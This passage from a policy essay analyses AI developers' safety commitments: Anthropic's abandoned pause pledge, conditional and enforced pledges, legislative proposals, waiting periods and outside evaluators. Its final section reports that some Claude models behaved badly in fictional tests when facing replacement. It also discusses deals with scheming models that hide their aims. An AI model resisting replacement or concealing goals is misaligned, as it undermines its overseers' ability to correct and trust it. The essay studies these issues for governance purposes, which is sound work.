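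Karnofsky replies that people should judge a revision by whether it improves the policy, and shouldn't presume that loosening a promise is bad. He warns that if critics punish companies for every correction, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes. That's fair, since a company that expects blame for any change has a reason to promise little. But if a company may revise a promise whenever it thinks a different policy would be better, outsiders learn from the promise only what the company thinks now. A better test is whether the company could have foreseen, when it made the promise, its reason for changing course.

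### Was the competition foreseeable?

By that test, Anthropic's excuse about competition is weak, and its excuse about politics is better. In 2023 it was already writing about reckless rivals and a race to the bottom. It now says it always expected the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, but hoped that by the time it needed them, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

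That hope was more reasonable in September 2023, when Britain was preparing to host a summit on AI safety, than it is now. Anthropic says that governments have since put competitiveness and economic growth first. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, admits that the company misjudged what the environment would be like. But if a pledge makes sense only with help from governments, the company should say so in the pledge. Mowshowitz makes the same point about commitments that depend on what rivals do. The 2023 exception covered only extreme emergencies, and Anthropic didn't mention ordinary competition until it widened the exception in 2024.

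The ambiguous test results were harder to foresee. Anthropic warned in 2023 that testing for dangerous capabilities was a young science, and it planned for tests that indicated danger too early. It didn't plan for years in which it couldn't show whether a model was safe or dangerous.

### Was it a precommitment at all?

The answer depends on whether Anthropic meant to keep the pledge once it became unattractive, and its staff seem to have disagreed about this. The 2023 policy called its third-level requirements "difficult, binding constraints", and some employees described the pledge in similar terms. But Karnofsky had always seen such policies as first drafts. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compared them to a minimum viable product, an early release that a company tries out and improves. He advised critics to focus less on how rigorous the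 commitments were and more on how often companies revised them. Thomas says that no version of Anthropic's policy made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document that the company expected to amend.

The pledge wasn't a precommitment in Elster's strict sense, since it closed off no options, though it did make some harder to take. Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for version 3.0, and Anthropic had to get the board's approval, publish the new text and put up with the criticism. These obstacles were weak. They didn't stop the company from narrowing its security standard in the month the standard first applied, and they would hardly have held it to a pause of several years. Williams and Freund were less worried than others about the loss of the pledge, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

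The pledge was a precommitment to the less demanding safeguards, but closer to a statement of hope about the more demanding ones. Outsiders couldn't tell the difference from the text, because Anthropic used the same word for both.

### What the pledge achieved

Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with dangerous weapons. Karnofsky agrees that the company wouldn't have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without a very similar policy, because the work required many departments with other priorities to cooperate. He is less sure that it was worth the effort.

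The policy also had effects outside the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union now require or encourage such frameworks. Anthropic published the first one and many of the others resemble it, though other developers might have written frameworks anyway because governments were pressing them to.

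All of this happened without a pause, so these benefits count toward the value of choosing the pledge. They may not have depended on the promise to pause, though. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked inside Anthropic mainly because everyone knew the leadership had publicly declared a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. If so, the new Roadmap could work just as well. Mowshowitz doubts that a company will work as hard to meet an aspiration as to avoid breaking a commitment. We can't settle this from the record of 2023 to 2026, because Anthropic had both the public goal and the threat of a pause throughout.

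Whether the pledge was unwise to choose depends on the alternative. It was probably better than having no policy, since it led to safeguards and imitators and required little more than effort and a short delay. But it was worse than a more honest pledge that Anthropic could have made at the time. The company could have promised to pause only where it knew what safeguards it needed, and stated from the start what it would do if close rivals carried on. That pledge might well have led to the same classifiers and imitators, with less damage to trust when the company changed course.

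Anthropic kept its pledge at the third level, and doing so was wise. Pausing for several years with careless rivals close behind would probably have been unwise, but the 2024 exception would have excused the company from doing so. The hardest case is one in which Anthropic was ahead and its evidence was ambiguous, and the company removed the pledge before anyone could find out how it would act.

### The choice in February 2026

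Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had once it had made the pledge. It could keep the pledge and pause when necessary, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the pledge but use the exception, which would give it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and add other safeguards. They prefer the last option. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0, but came to think that honesty about the company's constraints was better than a commitment it wouldn't keep, and that the Risk Reports and Roadmap partly made up for the loss of the pledge.

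Karnofsky considered waiting until Anthropic needed the exception but rejected the idea. He thought waiting would show other companies that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, and that nobody would be alarmed. Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change early was better than rewriting the policy just before a release.

This is a convincing case against keeping a pledge that the company no longer meant, but Anthropic could also have amended it. For example, it could have kept a firm promise to pause for any level whose safeguards it knew how to build, and openly made its promises for the other levels depend on what rivals did. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have made more unconditional promises, such as to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals, or to get the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They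 also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. They think that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

### The delays of 2026

Anthropic has slowed down since it dropped the pledge. In August 2026 it said it had paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced broader measures. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. It would wait at least six weeks, and longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

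Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic planned to use the time to align its models better and make their weights harder to steal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

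These decisions count against the view that a developer without a binding rule will never slow down alone. They also fit poorly with Kaplan's argument from February, since Anthropic delayed without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He sees a short delay as different, and it is easier to defend because six weeks gives a rival less time to overtake than a pause of several years would. The company can also choose to start a delay before any test has triggered one, and use it to work on whatever needs fixing.

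How much the delay hurt Anthropic is unclear. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares, which had started trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices can rise for many reasons, but investors clearly didn't punish the company. Critics were also putting pressure on Anthropic. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and just before that a coalition declared that it wasn't a safe AI laboratory. Mowshowitz promised in April to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Reasonable people could disagree about whether six weeks meets that condition.

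The delay should make outsiders somewhat more confident in Anthropic's discretion. Suppose they had thought Anthropic was equally likely to be a company that would pause even if doing so hurt it badly or one that would pause only if doing so hurt it little. If the first kind had a 60% chance of announcing such a delay and the second kind a 30% chance, the announcement would raise their confidence that Anthropic is the first kind from 50% to 67%. A delay that clearly hurt the company would be much stronger evidence, because the second kind would be very unlikely to announce one.

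We can't know what Anthropic would have done under the old rule, which might have required a longer stop. A few weeks before the announcement, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. This resembles one of the old policy's higher thresholds, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had reached that threshold, because METR looked at only one kind of task. If the pledge had still been in force, Anthropic might have stopped until it had much stronger security. Or it might have decided that METR's figures fell short of the threshold, used its exception for careless rivals, or amended the policy again, as it had in 2024 and 2025.

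## Which commitments by AI developers can be wise both to choose and to follow?

Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because it thought that pausing alone would achieve little. A developer that expects to reach the same conclusion later can promise to pause only if its rivals do too. It can also let outsiders penalize it for breaking a promise, promise something less demanding than a pause, or make promises to the AI systems themselves.

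### Pledges that depend on rivals

In the halting example, the danger is real in 30% of the cases in which the test fires. Halting then gains 100 if rivals halt as well and 20 if they carry on, while a needless halt loses 20. If *p* is the chance that rivals halt, halting is worth

0.3 × [100*p* + 20(1 − *p*)] − 0.7 × 20 = 24*p* − 8

which is zero when *p* = 1/3. If rivals are less likely than that to halt, a laboratory with an unconditional pledge would do better to break it. Now suppose the laboratory can see what its rivals do and has promised to halt only if they do. It gains 16 when they halt and loses nothing when they carry on, so once the test has fired its pledge is worth 16*p*. This is never negative, and never less than the value of the unconditional pledge. Unless it has harmful adoption effects, such a pledge is wise both to choose and to follow.

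Much depends on which rivals count. Suppose there are five, and each is 80% likely to halt whatever the others do. The chance that all five halt is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a clause that releases the laboratory if any one of them continues would release it about two times in three. Such a clause is too generous, because a rival that is years behind hardly reduces the benefit of halting. The pledge should specify how close to the frontier a company must be before its conduct matters. Even then the list may be long, because it may have to include Chinese developers as well as the other leading American ones. Amodei thinks the Chinese developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

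The pledge also has to define what counts as halting. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the training of its next model but released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out. A rival could say that Anthropic had halted or that it had not, depending on whether the rival itself wanted to halt.

Someone then has to check. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. Evaluators working inside each company could tell them, though not perfectly. Suppose rivals are equally likely to halt or carry on. The evaluators recognize 90% of genuine halts, and 20% of the time they report a halt when a rival is secretly carrying on. A pledge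 to halt whenever they report one is worth

0.5 × 0.9 × 16 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 = +6.4

An unconditional pledge would be worth +4, and a conditional pledge with perfect information would be worth +8. If the evaluators missed 40% of genuine halts, the conditional pledge would also be worth only +4, so checking would add no value.

Two laboratories that each promise to halt if the other does can both carry on without breaking their word. One of them could avoid this by halting briefly first and extending the halt only if the other followed. Suppose a short halt loses it a tenth as much as a full one if rivals carry on, or 0.8 instead of 8. Going first is then worthwhile if 16*p* exceeds 0.8(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above about 5%. Anthropic's six-week delay could have been an offer of this kind, but Amodei tied any extension to his own company's progress on safety, not to what rivals did.

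Competition law may also be an obstacle, since companies that agree to slow down are agreeing to compete less. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Amodei asked in September for antitrust waivers, while Altman didn't think companies needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on shared standards.

A developer that wants to continue can easily use a condition about rivals as an excuse, because it can nearly always find a competitor that looks careless. Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν* reports that Altman wrote in September that no American competitive pressure could justify recklessness. If he meant this literally, OpenAI has little use for the clause in its 2025 framework that lets it adjust its safeguards when a rival has none. A stricter clause would require the developer to halt unless it could show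 an outside body that the chance of its rivals halting was below one third, so doubt about what rivals were doing would be a reason to keep the pledge.

### Commitments that outsiders enforce

In the example, a developer that halts alone loses 8, so any penalty above 8 for breaking the pledge makes halting worthwhile even when rivals carry on. It is less obvious why a developer would volunteer for penalties that its competitors can avoid.

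*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this question with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that do well. Two developers race to complete a project that takes *W* steps. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost *c* and completes one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves *s* times as fast. They divide a small market benefit *b* each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a large prize *B*, which they share if they tie. With probability *p*<sub>r</sub>, a disaster makes an unsafe developer lose everything.

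Han and colleagues mostly set *W* at 100, *c* at 1, *b* at 4, *B* at 10,000 and *s* at 1.5. If the risk of disaster is 60%, a developer's average payoff per round comes to roughly this:

| | The other is safe | The other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51 | 1 |
| **Unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, yet both would get 51 if both were safe and only 31 if both were unsafe. In the model, this conflict arises when *p*<sub>r</sub> is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), here 33% and 78%. Below that range, both developers do better by cutting corners because the speed is worth the risk. Above it, the danger to the developers themselves is great enough that safe behaviour spreads without help.

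The range has two parts that call for different remedies. At a risk of 75%, a developer gets 51 by being safe alongside a safe rival and only 38 by cheating it, so each would be safe if it trusted the other to be. A conditional pledge that both could verify would be enough. When the risk is below about two-thirds, as in the table, a developer does better by cheating a safe rival, so trust is not enough without a sanction.

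Han and colleagues then let the developers agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement holds only if both accept it, and anyone who refuses may cut corners without punishment. A developer that accepts and then cuts corners loses speed. In one version its partner imposes this punishment and loses some speed too, while in the other an outside institution does it. Most of the developers willing to commit are safe only with a partner that has also committed, so those who refuse can't take advantage of them. This is the model's answer to why anyone would volunteer: refusing means racing against someone who is cutting corners as well. (Safety turned out similar overall when Han and colleagues made these developers safe with everyone.)

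The commitments helped most in the range where the developers' interests conflict. When a punisher gave up 0.3 units of speed to slow a cheat by 1 unit, developers who kept and enforced their agreements came to dominate the lower part of that range. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Sanctions from an institution produced similar results, though weaker ones had less effect. Han and colleagues also tried punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it had made a promise. When this punishment was strong and slowed the punisher little, it suppressed risk-taking even where the risk was low and speed benefited everyone in the race. Voluntary agreements avoided this because developers in low-risk races declined to make them.

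However, the model counts only what the racers gain and lose. It assumes that a disaster takes away the unsafe developer's winnings and harms nobody else, which is a strange assumption for the most dangerous AI systems. At a risk of 20%, the model favours cutting corners, but this advantage disappears if a disaster also does outsiders harm equal to two-thirds of the prize. Letting developers opt out could therefore be disastrous in practice even though it looks harmless in the model. The result supports sanctions for broken promises more than leaving the promise optional.

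### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the day he announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei proposed rules that no frontier developer could decline. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists his five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and report serious incidents.
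2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models. Regulators can block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build more capable successors. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
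5. Companies may not go past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no figures.

Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. A binding law would help make a commitment to halt wise both to choose and to follow. It would make rivals more likely to halt, which could raise the chance that they do above one third, and it would penalize a developer that carries on. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also insists that federal law should leave states free to go further and should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause. OpenAI had proposed a framework for legislation earlier in the year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*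 (2026) criticized it for setting out limits on state law much more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors it would rely on.

The Frontier Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in July, already includes some of these powers. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

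Altman and Brockman published their essay hours after Amodei's. They want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and a series of capability thresholds that developers may pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards for each. To pass the first, a developer would mainly have to show that it can monitor its models. Altman and Brockman suggest basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 8 means that the next piece of text is, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a random pick from eight equally likely options.

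A number is harder to reinterpret under pressure than a word like "Critical". But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without approaching the threshold. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from internal code, and that the essay leaves open who would enforce the limits. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

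Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Pachocki had also argued on 22 November that developers should agree on the monitoring improvements they need before crossing each threshold. OpenAI hadn't done this for its own Critical threshold when GPT-6 Astra approached it. The joint essay is still far from a complete commitment. It gives a reason for common rules and a possible trigger, but no threshold values or penalty. Its firmest statement is that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it.

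### Do the proposals serve the companies that make them?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation draws accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The technology critic Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company is winning the race he wants to slow. In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He concludes that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself.

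Other critics go further. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan commentary, claims the new rules would depend on a network of safety organizations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that large labs with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that Amodei never explains how to control the officials who could stop development. President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

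The charge of self-interest is weaker against some proposals than others. A waiting period most hurts the company with the best model, since others can catch up while it waits, so it would be a poor way for Anthropic to protect a lead. Licensing the evaluators is more open to abuse, because few organizations have the necessary experience and some already work with the companies they would assess. A commitment can serve a developer's interests and still be good. Developers are more likely to keep promises that suit them, and mutual restraint lasts only if each party gains from it. Karpf's argument does show that the companies shouldn't choose their own regulators or judge their own compliance.

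Others think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it will probably need an international agreement. He supports giving governments the power to block models, but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

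### Waiting periods

Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period before any law requires one. When it finishes training a model that surpasses its earlier ones, it now waits 14 days before using the model in research on making future models more capable. During that time, it can use the model for safety tests and alignment work once it considers the model safe to use internally, according to *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA*. Amodei describes the measure as an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He says even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation, as The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

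Lifland's group has modelled how much time such rules would buy. These are median estimates, and he stresses that they are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **60 to 90 days, required by law** | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| **14 days, kept up throughout** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

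By contrast, he estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Other research at the company continues during the postponement. So although the postponement attracted the most attention, it may slow progress much less than a two-week wait that Anthropic repeats for every model.

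A wait is useful mainly because people can study the model before it helps build another. In the halting example, halting after every alarm was worth +16, while first finding out whether the danger was real was worth +30. If waiting reduces the value by 1, and the laboratory acts honestly on what it learns, the wait is worthwhile as long as it shows whether the danger is real in more than about 7% of cases. It also puts less pressure on the people assessing the model than a pledge to pause for years, because they know the response will be short and the same each time.

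However, developers could evade the trigger. Amodei's legal version would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could improve its models in many small steps, none of them significant. In the figures for 60 to 90 days, Lifland generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. If the rule covered only large ones, adopting it might mostly change how companies divide up their work. Measuring each new model's improvement against the last model that went through a full wait would prevent this.

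### Evaluators and the White House Accord

Developers can also keep promises to give outsiders access without giving up much. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools much like those its own risk assessment teams use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic can require it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how the models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

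Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But Karpf points out that banks listen to examiners because the government can punish the banks, and METR can't punish Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell notes that large banks have whole teams of examiners and says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Mowshowitz thinks the companies have already fallen somewhat short of giving employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect.

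Evaluators are most valuable when combined with a penalty. If outsiders notice only a quarter of broken pledges, the penalty has to exceed 8/0.25 = 32 to make halting alone worthwhile. If evaluators raise that share to 80%, a penalty above 10 is enough. Evaluators could also confirm that a company had observed its 14-day wait, which would be almost impossible for outsiders to check.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was meant to spread such practices across the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, and the Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. Amodei presents it as support for the embedded evaluators he had proposed earlier that month.

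Because the accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty, developers give up little by signing it or by keeping most of it. A signature is therefore weak evidence about a company, since careless developers would be willing to sign too. The accord could still be worth having if the companies use it to establish evaluators everywhere, because a conditional pledge depends on the information about rivals that evaluators would provide. But the accord covers only procedure, which makes it easy to keep because the hardest decision is left open. A developer could follow every procedure, receive an alarming report, publish it and carry on.

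### Promises to AI systems

Developers have also begun to make promises to their own models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released, and of future models it used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they expressed about later models, though not to act on them. One of its reasons was safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement, and a model that expects its weights to survive may have less reason to resist.

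A promise to store the weights of old models does well both as a plan to choose and as a plan to follow. Storage is cheap compared with training, and a company may want its old models for research anyway, so it has little reason to break its word later. The main doubts are whether the promise would still be kept if the company failed or was bought, and whether stored weights give thieves another target.

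Rewards for cooperation are a harder case. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose that developers offer something of value to a model that has hidden aims, in return for revealing them or doing honest safety work. Suppose a confession is worth 100 to the developer and giving the reward is worth −5. If the model believes the developer's promise of a reward, making that promise is worth +95. Once the model has confessed, giving the reward is still worth −5, so the developer is in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker when she reaches town.

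A capable model could foresee this. If the reward is worth 20 by the model's own aims and staying hidden is worth 8, the model should confess only if it thinks the developer is more than 40% likely to keep its promise. The developer has a reason to do so if it hopes to make similar deals with later models, which may learn from public records how it treated earlier ones. Breaking the promise saves the developer 5, so it should keep the promise if breaking it would lower the chance of another deal worth 95 by more than about 5 percentage points. This reason disappears if the developer expects never to need such cooperation again, and later models might not hear about a promise it broke in private.

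A person promised a reward would want a contract, but an AI system can't sue to enforce one. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law should let AI systems hold property and make contracts, partly so that they and humans can rely on each other's promises. A more modest step that a developer could take today is to pay the reward in advance to an independent trustee, who would have to spend it on the agreed purpose once an evaluator confirmed that the model had done its part. The developer would then gain nothing by changing its mind, and the promise would not depend on whether a court recognized the model as a party.

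The model would still need to know that the offer was real. Developers routinely test models with invented situations, so a model may reasonably take a generous offer for another test. *Being honest with AIs* (Lukas Finnveden, 2025) suggests reserving a special phrase for statements the developer guarantees are true. This only works if the developer never uses the phrase in a test, even when a false offer would reveal something important about a dangerous model.
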